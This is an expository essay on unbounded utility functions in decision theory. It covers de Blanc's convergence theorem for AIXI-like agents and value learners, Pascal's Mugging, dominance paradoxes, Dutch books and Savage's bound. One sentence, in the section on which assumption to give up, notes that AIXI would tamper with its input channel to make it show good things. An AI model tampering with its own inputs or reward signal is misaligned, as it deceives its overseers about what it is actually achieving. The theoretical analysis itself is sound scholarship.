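De Blanc's hypotheses are all deterministic, but AIXI's environments can involve chance, which allows a shorter argument. One such environment is a program that tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the program searches for an outcome with a utility of at least 2ⁿ and delivers it. If utility is computable and has no upper limit, the search always succeeds. The program is a St Petersburg gamble, and it is short enough to have a substantial weight in the prior.

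### Policies and long histories

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem from an agent that acts once to one that, like AIXI, alternates between acting and perceiving forever. An environment determines each perception from all the agent's actions so far, and a policy determines each action from all previous actions and perceptions. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

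A computer can never read an infinite sequence to the end, so the theorem uses a notion of unboundedness based on finite sequences. A utility function is computably unbounded from above if a program can find, for any amount of utility, a finite sequence of perceptions that guarantees at least that amount, whatever comes afterwards. Suppose the agent perceives each day whether there is cake, and utility is the number of days with cake before the first day without. (An endless run of cake counts as 0, so that every sequence has a finite value.) Five days of cake followed by a day without guarantee a utility of 5, and a program can write out such a sequence for any number of days.

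If the utility function is still computably unbounded from above given what the agent has seen, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined. If the function is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined. If both hold, every policy's expected utility is undefined, because it can't be both plus and minus infinity.

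The environments in the proof produce a fixed sequence of perceptions whatever the agent does, so they affect every policy. They also reproduce everything the agent has seen so far. By Bayes' rule, such an environment is at least as probable after the evidence as before it, so gathering more data does not remove the problem.

These environments treat all policies alike, but a small change to the construction keeps them from dropping out when the agent compares two actions. Some computable environments deliver the huge utility only if the agent's next action is A, and others only if it is B. The difference in value between A and B then has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of −1 or less.

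### One unbounded hypothesis in the pool

De Blanc proved the theorems for an agent that knows its utility function, and extending them to value learners is an inference. In Dewey's formula, the agent averages its value hypotheses within each history, and the average works like a single utility function. Suppose one hypothesis U is computably unbounded from above and always has a credence of at least c, while the weighted values of all the others stay between −M and M. The average is then at least c × U − M wherever U is positive, so it is also computably unbounded from above. With c = 10⁻⁹, as in the baking agent, every policy has an infinite or undefined value.

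Dewey's histories include the agent's actions as well as its perceptions. The argument still holds if some perceptions guarantee a high value whatever the agent did to get them.

The average can stay bounded if the agent's credence in U falls as quickly as U rises. For example, if its credence after seeing n cakes is 1/(n + 1), the hypothesis that n cakes are worth n contributes n/(n + 1), which never reaches 1. But seeing more cakes usually shouldn't count against the hypothesis that cakes are valuable, let alone at exactly this rate.

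Two unbounded hypotheses with opposite signs could also cancel, but only if their credences match almost exactly, as with the reversed cake hypothesis. Hypotheses about different things do not cancel. If cakes are good without limit under one hypothesis and smoke is bad without limit under another, some worlds have many cakes and little smoke while others have the reverse. The average of the two utility functions is then unbounded in both directions, and every policy's expected value is undefined.

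### Which assumption to give up

De Blanc suggests four ways to escape the theorem. The simplest is a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence under any prior.

The utility function could instead be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility is unbounded, but de Blanc states that every policy has a finite expected utility. That holds for the prior he uses as an illustration, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2^(−i), because the complexity of a program's output grows only about as fast as the logarithm of its number. It does not hold for Solomonoff's weights. A program can specify the number n in about log n + 2 log log n bits, with logarithms to base 2. Since K × 2^(−K) shrinks as K grows, a world that displays n and then nothing else contributes at least a constant times

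log n / (n × (log n)²) = 1 / (n log n),

and the sum of these terms over all n is infinite.

Some unbounded utility functions do have finite expectations under Solomonoff's prior. Suppose that, for a given action, we choose increasing thresholds n₁, n₂, … so that the chance of getting more than n_j cakes is below 2^(−j), and that utility starts at 0 and rises by 1 as the number of cakes passes each threshold. The expected utility is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. By de Blanc's theorem, however, this utility function must grow more slowly than any unbounded function a computer can calculate. An agent could not compute it, and it would hardly differ from a bounded function over any range of outcomes that people can describe.

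The third suggestion is to let utility depend on the world itself, rather than on what the agent perceives. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, gives an independent reason to want this. AIXI can optimise only its own input, so given the chance it would tamper with the input channel to make it show good things. De Blanc's theorem does not cover utility functions about the world, though he thinks the argument might extend to some of them. The argument extends easily if a program can generate a world with any number of cakes and the agent values the cakes whether or not it sees them.

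Finally, the agent could consider fewer hypotheses. The post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, from 2011, shows by accident how this works. It presents a set of worlds in which hypothesis number i has probability 3/4ⁱ and delivers fewer than 2ⁱ units, whatever the agent does. With utility equal to the number of units, the expected utility is less than

3 × (2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + …) = 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3,

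although the utility function is unbounded.

This does not refute the theorem, because de Blanc's agent must include every computable function that fits its data. A commenter described a function that matches the fourth hypothesis on the list for every action already tried but gives −k for every other action k. Both fit the data equally well, so if one belongs on the list, so does the other. The post's author accepted this. The example still correctly describes an agent that has excluded nearly all computable worlds, and such an agent can use an unbounded utility function.

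Another commenter thought the theorem "very easy to 'oversell'", because so much depends on the computable lower bound. The agent must be able to set a minimum for a hypothesis's probability before knowing whether its program will ever halt. A third commenter suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility, which would make the sum converge. But nobody can calculate that probability in general, since finding the utility may require running a program that never halts. An agent that used such a prior would violate the theorem's second assumption, so the theorem would not apply to it.

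### Making high stakes improbable

Dividing probabilities by stakes is called the leverage penalty, and it has a possible justification. Yudkowsky (2013) discusses it in *Pascal's Muggle* as an answer to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save an astronomical number of lives. If the number is a googolplex, or 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, Solomonoff's prior doesn't make the promise improbable enough to ignore, because a googolplex has a short description.

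The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to treat the promise as far less probable than its complexity implies. If N people exist, only a handful can each be solely responsible for what happens to all N. An agent that could be any of these people should therefore start with a probability of roughly 1/N that it is in that position. Yudkowsky adds that one can make the same argument about events in a network of causes instead of people.

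The leverage penalty alone does not make the sum converge. A probability of 1/N of saving N lives contributes 1 life, a probability of 1/(N + 1) of saving N + 1 lives contributes another, and so on for ever. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the complexity penalty, so that each hypothesis contributes about

2^(−K) × (1/N) × N = 2^(−K).

These terms have a finite sum. Updating on evidence cannot make it diverge, because updating multiplies each term by a likelihood of at most 1 and divides the total by the probability of the evidence.

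The penalty allows an agent to believe in stakes on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far are responsible for about 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 10⁻⁶⁸. An agent can overcome that prior with 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes deliver about a million bits per second.

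Under a leverage penalty, an agent would need about a googol (10¹⁰⁰) bits of evidence to believe it could affect a googolplex lives, more than anyone could ever receive. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. If the equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, an agent with a leverage penalty must reject the equations, however well they fit.

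Yet the agent may still act sensibly. If the stranger tears open the sky, and this is a billion times more likely if the promise is true, the probability that the promise is true rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N. The expected number of lives saved is then a billion, whatever N is, so the agent pays. Yudkowsky is uneasy about an agent that pays while almost perfectly certain that the money will do no good. He suggests that an agent that sees the sky torn open should reconsider its prior instead of just updating it.

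This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the penalty. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 10⁻¹² to seeing the sky open and knows that it would then give the promise a probability of 1/1,000. Its present probability for the promise should be at least 10⁻¹⁵, which is far greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky describes the problem as "wide-open".

The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising way to justify refusing to pay the mugger is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying. It concedes that penalising large utilities does not prevent every reckless long shot.

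A leverage penalty has further problems for a value learner. An amplification multiplies the value of a world without adding any people or events to it, so Hanson's reasoning gives no reason to think it improbable. A penalty based on utility instead of numbers would cover amplifications, but it would make the agent's beliefs about facts depend on its beliefs about value. For example, if the agent learned that cakes matter more than it had thought, it would have to lower its estimate of how many cakes exist.

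### Restricting what the agent can believe

Some people would keep utility unbounded but let an agent give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes at a time, so that every expected value is a finite sum. One motivation is that a finite machine can consider only finitely many possibilities.

The agent's choices then depend on when it stops calculating. If it considers only the first ten tosses of the St Petersburg gamble, it values the gamble at 10 units and prefers a certain 15, but if it considers twenty, it prefers the gamble. Under de Blanc's assumptions, however many hypotheses the agent has considered about an untried action, infinitely many remain that would each raise or lower its running total by at least 1.

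It is also unclear what unbounded utility means for such an agent. If it can conceive of only a million outcomes, the utility of the best one is a bound. Perhaps each decision involves only finitely many outcomes, but there are infinitely many decisions an agent might face. In that case, a single decision can still have infinitely many possible outcomes. For example, when parents decide how to raise a child, their decision affects what the child would do in each of those situations. The agent could represent its beliefs as an endless series of longer and longer finite lists, but it would need a reason to put the possibilities in one order rather than another.

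A less severe restriction allows infinitely many outcomes but only gambles with finite expected utility. For example, an action that leads to n cakes with probability 2⁻ⁿ is acceptable because its expected value is 2. Mixing two acceptable gambles gives another acceptable gamble, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction requires only this. An acceptable gamble also remains acceptable after the agent learns something that had positive probability. A mixture of infinitely many acceptable gambles is allowed only if its expected utility is finite, which excludes the St Petersburg gamble, a mixture of infinitely many certain prizes.

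However, this restricts beliefs as well as preferences. If utility is computable and unbounded, no action is acceptable under Solomonoff's prior. The agent must give up that prior for one that makes large utilities much less probable.

People's actual beliefs probably don't meet this condition. Suppose that utility grows in proportion to the number of happy lives. A distant civilisation might learn to compute with almost no energy, which could allow 10¹⁰⁰ times as many lives as we would otherwise expect. Space might also extend enormously far beyond what we can see. Each possibility seems to have at least a one in a hundred chance of being true, and each would multiply the utility at stake by far more than a hundred. Once we accept one such possibility, a still larger universe is not much harder to believe in. An agent that meets the condition must reject this pattern at some point and become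 extremely confident that the universe is not vast, even if vast universes are almost as simple to describe as small ones.

One can reply that much of a vast universe would be beyond the reach of the agent's choices. Physical limits may also rule out the more extreme possibilities. For example, a civilisation that computes with almost no energy would still have to correct its errors. These replies make infinite expectations less likely in practice, but they do not show that a rational agent must give the remaining possibilities probabilities low enough to keep expected value finite.

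Even if St Petersburg gambles could never occur, how an agent would rank them might still count against its preferences. Similarly, if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the inconsistency still worries us after we learn that B is impossible.

### General utility functions for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, defined on whole histories of actions and perceptions, but keeps the 2^(−K) weights.

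Wyeth and Hutter first have to decide what an agent should do about hypotheses that stop making predictions. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI's pool includes them. If a hypothesis predicts nothing after step 10, the missing probability could represent a chance that the agent dies at that point, in which case the utility function must also assign values to finite histories. Or it could represent complete ignorance about what comes next. In that case, they use the Choquet integral, which for a bounded utility function is the lowest expected utility among all the ways of filling in the missing probability. The utility function still needs a bound, because the integral can be infinite for an unbounded non-negative function.

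Wyeth and Hutter's main condition is that the utility function must be continuous. This means that for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first n steps must both approach its own utility as n grows. Events in the very distant future can therefore make only a small difference to utility. Under this condition, they show that an optimal policy exists.

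Their continuity condition already implies that utility is bounded, although they do not mention this. At each step there are only finitely many possible actions and perceptions. If utility had no upper limit, it would also have none among the histories that begin with some particular first step, because combining finitely many bounded sets gives a bounded set. The same would hold for some second step after that, and so on, which gives an infinite history. However many of its first steps we fix, utility would have no upper limit among the histories that share them, which continuity rules out.

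The utility function that counts days of cake before the first day without cake shows the conflict between being unbounded and being continuous. It is unbounded, but it is discontinuous at the endless run of cake, because a run of any length can still continue to an arbitrarily high count before it ends. Wyeth and Hutter's agents therefore avoid de Blanc's theorem in the same way as the original AIXI. This depends on the set of perceptions being finite. De Blanc allows any natural number as a perception, so a utility function that values a history at the first number the agent sees is both continuous and unbounded.

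Wyeth hopes to place some constraints on reasonable utility functions for AIXI-like agents, but says in *AIXI with general utility functions* that writing down one that is both safe and useful is unlikely to be easy.

A bounded utility function can be discontinuous, and then the agent may have no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent can claim a reward once, at a time of its choosing, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Claiming it at step 2 gives 0.5 and at step 100 gives 0.99, while never claiming it gives 0. Every policy has a finite value, but whichever step the agent plans to claim the reward at, it would get more by waiting one more step.

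## Which principles of rational choice unbounded utilities violate

Unbounded utilities conflict with principles about how to rank options, whether or not the ranking is based on numbers. An agent whose expected values are infinite or undefined might still be able to rank its options by using a richer system of numbers or by comparing them directly, but this would not remove the conflict.

### A lottery that is better than itself

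A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a mixture is a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries. Write A ≺ B if the agent prefers B to A. No agent's preferences can meet all three of these conditions:

- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never has both A ≺ B and B ≺ A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is an outcome x₀ and an endless sequence of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which each is more than twice as good as the last, measured from x₀. Formally, x₀ ≺ ½x₀ + ½x₁, and xₖ ≺ ½x₀ + ½xₖ₊₁ for every k from 1 upwards.
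- **Dominance.** If Aᵢ ≺ Bᵢ for every i, and the probabilities pᵢ add up to 1, then the mixture Σ pᵢAᵢ ≺ Σ pᵢBᵢ. The mixtures may have infinitely many parts.

If value is the number of cakes, the outcomes 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on meet the second condition. An even chance of three cakes is better than one certain cake, an even chance of nine is better than three, and so on. Let L be the lottery that gives no cakes with probability 1/2, one cake with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, nine with probability 1/16, and so on. We can describe L in two ways:

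| Probability | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | no cakes | even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 cake | even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 cakes | even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 cakes | even chance of 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

In the second description, the chance of one cake is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the chance of three is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the chances of no cakes add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. So both descriptions give the same lottery. But each entry in the last column is better than the one to its left, so dominance implies L ≺ L, which antisymmetry rules out.

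The proof does not use expected values, and it doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries or that its preferences are transitive. It rearranges an infinite sum, which can change the total in the Pasadena gamble, but here the terms are probabilities. They are all positive and add up to 1, so their order makes no difference.

An agent can avoid this problem by giving up dominance and treating all infinitely valuable lotteries as equally good, or as impossible to compare. It then has no preference between a lottery with a 1% chance of a St Petersburg gamble and a 99% chance of a billion years of torture, and a lottery with a 99% chance of the gamble and a 1% chance of the torture.

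### A contradiction from weaker principles

A weaker form of dominance also leads to a contradiction. Write A ≼ B if B is at least as good as A, so that A ≺ B means that A ≼ B but not B ≼ A. These four conditions are inconsistent:

- **Unbounded utilities.** As before, except that each outcome need only be at least twice as good as the last: x₀ ≺ x₁, and xₖ ≼ ½x₀ + ½xₖ₊₁ for every k from 1 upwards.
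- **Intermediate mixtures.** If A ≺ B and p lies strictly between 0 and 1, then A ≺ pA + (1 − p)B ≺ B.
- **Weak dominance.** If Aᵢ ≼ Bᵢ for every i, then Σ pᵢAᵢ ≼ Σ pᵢBᵢ.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.

Consider two lotteries over 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, … cakes:

| Cakes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | 8/81 | 16/243 | … |
| N | 1/9 | 8/27 | 16/81 | 32/243 | 64/729 | … |

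M is the same as a 3/4 chance of N and a 1/4 chance of nothing. N is better than nothing, because it is at least as good as an 8/9 chance of one cake. The principle of intermediate mixtures therefore implies that N is better than M.

But M is also at least as good as N:

1. Replace M's single cake with no cakes. The new lottery is no better than M, and it gives nothing with probability 5/9.
2. Regroup the new lottery as a 1/9 chance of nothing, an 8/27 chance of a fair coin toss for two cakes, a 16/81 chance of a toss for four cakes, and so on.
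3. Replace each toss for 2n cakes with n certain cakes, which are no better. The result is N.

An agent that treats all infinitely valuable lotteries as equal violates the intermediate mixtures condition but meets the other three. For this agent, a one-in-a-million chance of N is as good as N itself.

### Gains and losses without limit

If losses are unbounded too, even that agent contradicts itself. Suppose that for any possible gain, there is a loss so bad that a 1/3 chance of the loss outweighs a 2/3 chance of the gain, and that the same holds with gains and losses exchanged. Now take a lottery with these outcomes:

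| Change in value | +1 | −2 | +7 | −14 | +31 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |

We can pair each gain with the loss that follows it. The gain of 1 is twice as likely as the loss of 2, so this pair averages 0, and so does every later pair. The lottery is then a mixture of parts that are each worth 0, so it should be no better than 0. But we can also set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain after it. The first of these pairs averages (−2 − 2 + 7)/3 = 1, the second averages (−14 − 14 + 31)/3 = 1, and so on. Every part, including the first gain, is now worth 1, so the lottery should be at least as good as 1.

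This contradiction requires only transitivity and a very modest form of dominance: if every part of a mixture is at least as good as a given outcome, so is the mixture, and if every part is no better than that outcome, the mixture is no better either. The contradiction therefore applies to the value learner with unbounded hypotheses about cakes and smoke.

### The countable sure-thing principle

We can also express dominance in terms of what an agent might learn. Russell and Isaacs call this version the countable sure-thing principle in *Infinite Prospects* (2020). It applies to any finite or countably infinite list of events that do not overlap, together cover every possible state of the world, and each have positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given every event on the list, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better given at least one of them, then B is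 better overall. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a central part of orthodox decision theory since 1954, is the same except that the list must be finite.

The St Petersburg gamble violates the countable version because it always pays a finite prize but is better than every finite prize. Russell and Isaacs conclude that no sure outcome could be exactly as good as the gamble. An outcome no better than some finite prize is worse than the gamble, and an outcome better than every finite prize is better than the gamble, since the gamble is certain to pay less. The argument applies to any kind of infinite number an agent might use as a utility.

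Suppose an agent plays the gamble and wins 16 units. Someone offers to exchange the prize for a coin toss that gives a fresh St Petersburg gamble on heads and nothing on tails. Even if the fresh gamble had to stop after 40 tosses, the offer would be worth 20 units, so the agent accepts. It would accept the offer whatever prize it had won. By the countable sure-thing principle, it should therefore prefer a half-chance of the gamble to the whole gamble before it sees the prize, which is absurd. If the offer is repeated each time the agent holds a prize, the agent keeps accepting, and after ten rounds it has nothing with probability 1,023/1,024.

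A value learner can get into the same position without anyone offering it a gamble. Suppose it can make either one cake or one pie but does not know what each is worth. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it gives a credence of 2⁻ⁿ to a cake being worth 2ⁿ units, and it has the same credences, independently, about a pie. Each of its value hypotheses is bounded, but a cake and a pie both have infinite expected value. If the designer tells it what a cake is worth, it makes a pie, however much that is, because the cake's value is now known to be finite and the pie's expected value is still infinite. For the same reason, it makes a cake if the designer tells it what a pie is worth.

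### From switching to a sure loss

Russell and Isaacs use a similar case to show that these preferences can cost an agent money. Lin values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble in dollars. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for a second, independent St Petersburg gamble in exchange for hers. Travelling to the stranger's house to trade costs $50, so Lin expects to come out ahead and goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still unresolved and worth more to her than the $116 she would now get for it, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done this whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she was certain to lose $50.

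If Lin foresees this, she can stay at home. Suppose instead that the stranger will visit her, tell her what her ticket has won, and offer her the other ticket in exchange for hers and $100. Lin can prevent the visit by paying $50. She knows that she would accept the exchange whatever she heard, which would leave her with a St Petersburg ticket and $100 less. She now prefers keeping her own ticket and having $50 less, so she pays. Yet she could have listened to the stranger, kept her ticket and paid nothing.

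Lin has paid to avoid free information. By Good's theorem, an agent that maximises a well-defined expected utility never does this under ideal conditions. This matters for value learners because their design relies on the agent wanting to find out which hypothesis is right.

Lin could also choose a plan at the start and stick to it even when it begins to look bad. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only her first choice. Sticking to a plan also would not resolve the contradictions about L, M and N, because they involve no sequence of choices.

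### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) constructs one against any agent with unbounded utility. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe it as an infinite series of bets on when a fair coin first lands tails:

| | Tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected gain |
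|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 3/2 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 1/4 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 1/8 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 1/16 |
| … | | | | | … |

Bet 1 also loses 1 unit if the coin never lands tails, an outcome with probability zero. Every bet has a positive expected gain, and these gains add up to 2 units. But anyone who takes all the bets loses exactly 1 unit. For example, if tails first comes on toss 4, bet 4 wins 45 units and bet 5 loses 46.

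The loss is certain only if the agent takes infinitely many bets. If it takes only the first ten, it gains 3,069 units when tails first comes on toss 10, which is enough to give the package an expected gain of almost 2 units. The stakes must also keep growing, so the series of bets cannot continue forever against an agent with bounded utility. The argument also works without money, and *Trust in Bayes* restates it for an agent whose utility is unbounded in human lives or in mathematical theorems proved.

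Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Dutch books prove nothing when they need infinitely many bets. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Taking one more piece is better whatever else she takes, yet taking every piece is a disaster. Infinitely many good deals can therefore add up to a bad one even without chance or unbounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues would have the agent judge whole sets of McGee's bets instead of each bet separately. Taking a finite number is better than taking none, and taking none is better than taking all, but no set is best.

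This is a good answer to McGee, but Russell and Isaacs point out that it doesn't help Lin. For every set of apple pieces Eve could take, there is a better one, so she can hardly be blamed for choosing a set she could have improved on. But Lin had an option that no other was certain to beat, and she chose one that was certain to be worse.

Arntzenius and colleagues also discuss an agent that loses money through a short series of exchanges. In their view each of its choices is rational, and it loses only because it cannot bind its future self. Russell and Isaacs reply that the same defence would excuse people who violate Savage's finite principle. Anyone who accepts the defence gives up one of the main arguments for maximising expected utility.

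### Can the principles be restricted?

One could keep Savage's finite principle and reject the countable version, though Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for the first apply equally to the second. An agent should not choose a worse plan just because it will learn something, whether there are five things it might learn or infinitely many. Before we look out of a window, for example, we have no finite list of everything we might see.

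A narrower restriction of the countable principle would exempt only gambles that are better than all their possible outcomes. The argument for this is that St Petersburg gambles cause problems for many theories, so a strange result about them is weak evidence against any one theory, and that rules developed for finite cases may need adjusting. But maximising a bounded utility function satisfies the countable principle without exceptions. An agent with a broad prior and an unbounded utility function would also need the exemption for every choice it makes, since all its actions have infinite or undefined value.

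The lottery with unlimited gains and losses is even harder to dismiss. If a mixture of lotteries can be worse than some outcome although each lottery in it is at least as good as that outcome, it is doubtful that the agent's numbers still measure utility in the sense decision theory requires.

Similar constructions also violate a much weaker principle when value is unbounded in both directions, so the problem remains even if dominance over infinite mixtures is too strong a demand. The weaker principle requires only that if every part of a mixture is better than one cake, the mixture is better than no cakes.

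Nobody could really sell Lin her tickets, because nobody could pay every possible prize. This protects an agent from fraud, but its own beliefs can still leave it with undefined expected values. The value learner choosing between a cake and a pie has this problem without any bookmaker if its credences fall too slowly as the utilities at stake grow.

There are also good arguments for unbounded utility. McGee himself pointed out that if your utility is bounded, you must be willing to trade a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided those years start far enough in the future. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs find both examples persuasive and admit that "we're not sure what to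 think".

### What each remedy gives up

Bounding the utility function removes the endless sequence of ever-better outcomes and keeps all the other principles. Capping values has the same effect, as does rescaling every value hypothesis to one finite range, although rescaling makes the agent ignore how much is at stake under each hypothesis. Majority voting among the hypotheses avoids averaging but can violate transitivity, because majorities can favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

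Weak expectations violate weak dominance. We can divide the outcomes of the Pasadena gamble into finite groups, matching each loss with enough gains that every group has an average payoff of at least 2. Weak dominance then implies that the gamble is worth at least 2, but its weak expectation is about 0.69.

An agent that compares options by the expected difference between them cannot rank Lin's two tickets, because the expected difference is undefined. The agent therefore violates completeness, the principle that any two options can be ranked. It also violates the countable sure-thing principle, which ranks her own ticket higher because it is better given every possible result of the other. Ranking by stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of reaching each level of value, satisfies the countable sure-thing principle but violates completeness even for simple choices, such as one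 certain cake against an even chance of three cakes. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that stochastic dominance can also conflict with the idea that distant lives we cannot affect should not change how we rank our options.

An agent can use infinite numbers to distinguish between infinitely good outcomes, but the proofs above hold whichever numbers it uses. If finite values can keep doubling, the agent must still give up some form of dominance.

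Ignoring small probabilities violates dominance even for finite mixtures. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million and prefers a two-in-a-million chance of a billion cakes to one certain cake. If it has only a one-in-four chance of receiving whichever option it picks, the chance of a billion cakes falls to one in two million. The agent ignores that chance, so it switches to the single cake.

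The most radical response is for the agent to stop representing uncertainty by probabilities and have no preferences between lotteries. It would then need another way to represent uncertainty, and Dewey's formula would no longer apply.

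## Bounded utility functions

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice was the first sound foundation for expected utility that took neither probabilities nor utilities as given. It also rules out unbounded utility, although Savage did not realise this when he published it.

### How Savage's axioms force a bound

In Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. For example, using an old oven gives ten cakes if the oven works and none if it doesn't. If an agent's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's seven axioms, those preferences determine a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence.

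Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, published a proof that these utilities must be bounded, and Savage added a footnote about it to his second edition in 1972. The contradiction comes mainly from four of the axioms:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and any assignment of consequences to states counts as an act.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, only the remaining states matter to the choice between them.
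- A better consequence is still better given any event of positive probability.
- If one act is at least as good as every possible consequence of another, it is at least as good as the other act.

If utility has no upper limit, then one of the acts is a St Petersburg gamble, which is better than any single consequence. Raising only the smallest prize, from 2 units to 4, gives a new gamble that is better if the coin lands heads on the first toss and the same otherwise, so it is better overall. But the old gamble is better than every possible consequence of the new one, so it must also be at least as good as the new one, which is a contradiction.

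Savage needed the last axiom for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. The other six are enough for acts with finitely many, and they allow unbounded utility.

Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, attributes the bound on utility to a different axiom, which requires the agent to compare all acts. Wakker keeps Savage's other axioms and extends the theorem to unbounded utility by leaving out acts without a finite expected utility. An act qualifies if cutting off its most extreme consequences, at a high enough level, changes its expected utility by as little as we like. This condition includes acts whose utilities are normally distributed but excludes St Petersburg gambles.

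The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* also weakens the axioms, and concludes that Savage's theorem is no reason to believe utility is bounded. Under the new axioms, St Petersburg gambles have infinite utility, and gambles with both infinite gains and infinite losses have undefined utility, just as some functions have no integral. A commenter compared this to avoiding Arrow's theorem about voting systems by excluding the elections that cause trouble. The commenter added that some people give these gambles positive credence and have preferences about them. The author replied that Savage's axioms exclude even more preferences.

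The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms are a rival foundation in which every prospect has a finite utility but there is no limit to how large utilities can be. This is possible because the agent faces only the gambles that its world contains and cannot construct others at will.

An agent can have unbounded utility and satisfy reasonable axioms if, given its beliefs, none of its options is a St Petersburg gamble. By de Blanc's theorem, an agent with Solomonoff's prior and a computable, unbounded utility function does not meet that condition, so it would have no options to compare under Wakker's theorem.

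### What countable independence allows

Russell and Isaacs reach a slightly weaker conclusion than Fishburn. They restate their countable sure-thing principle for lotteries as a dominance principle for infinite mixtures, which they call countable independence.

Countable independence rules out an endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline, but it does not rule out infinite value. In one example, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and she values the aquarium infinitely more than the park. She compares lotteries by the chance of the aquarium and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy countable independence, even though no real-valued utility function can represent them.

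Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that all complete and transitive preferences that satisfy the principle have a similar form. Each outcome gets a possibly infinite list of numbers between −1 and 1. The agent takes the expectation of each entry and compares lotteries by the first expectation, then by the second if the first are equal, and so on, as a dictionary orders words. The list always has a first entry, so there cannot be an endless series of ever more important levels. An agent may care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, and infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, for ever, but it may not care infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the previous day's, for ever.

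If we make the usual assumption that nothing is infinitely better than anything else, only ordinary bounded utility remains. A value learner has good reason to assume this, because otherwise a hypothesis that controlled the first entry of the list would outweigh all the others.

Russell and Isaacs find most other arguments for bounded utility unconvincing. They argue that the feeling that a tiny chance of a huge prize isn't worth much is poor evidence for it, because people are bad at judging large numbers. In one experiment they cite, people would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000.

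### Three proposals for a value learner

The simplest proposal is to give credence only to bounded utility functions. This guarantees that every expected value exists if there are finitely many of them. With infinitely many, expected values can still be undefined, because the bounds can grow as fast as the credences shrink, as they do with amplifications. Even among finitely many, a utility function with a credence of 10⁻⁹ and values of up to 10¹⁵ can outweigh all the others.

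A stronger proposal is to give all the hypotheses the same bound. If every value lies between 0 and 1, so does every expected value, whatever the agent's prior and the order in which it averages. A hypothesis with a fixed credence of 10⁻⁹ can then change the difference in expected value between two actions by at most 10⁻⁹. This normally prevents an unlikely hypothesis from swamping the others, but not when the actions have almost the same value under the others. Suppose n cakes are worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ under the agent's main hypothesis, and the agent already has thirty. Another cake adds less than 10⁻⁹, so a hypothesis with a credence of 10⁻⁹ can outweigh it.

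The remaining proposal leaves the hypotheses unbounded but passes every value through a bounded curve f before averaging:

V(a) = Σ P(h given a) × [ Σ P(U given h) × f(U(h)) ].

For values of zero or more, one such curve is f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100). With this curve, the agent that can bake ten cakes or use a factory with a one-in-a-million chance of delivering a St Petersburg number of them chooses to bake. Under the hypothesis that n cakes are worth n, ten cakes now have a value of 0.095. A St Petersburg number of cakes has an expected value of about 0.068, the same as seven certain cakes, and the factory's expected value is only a millionth of that.

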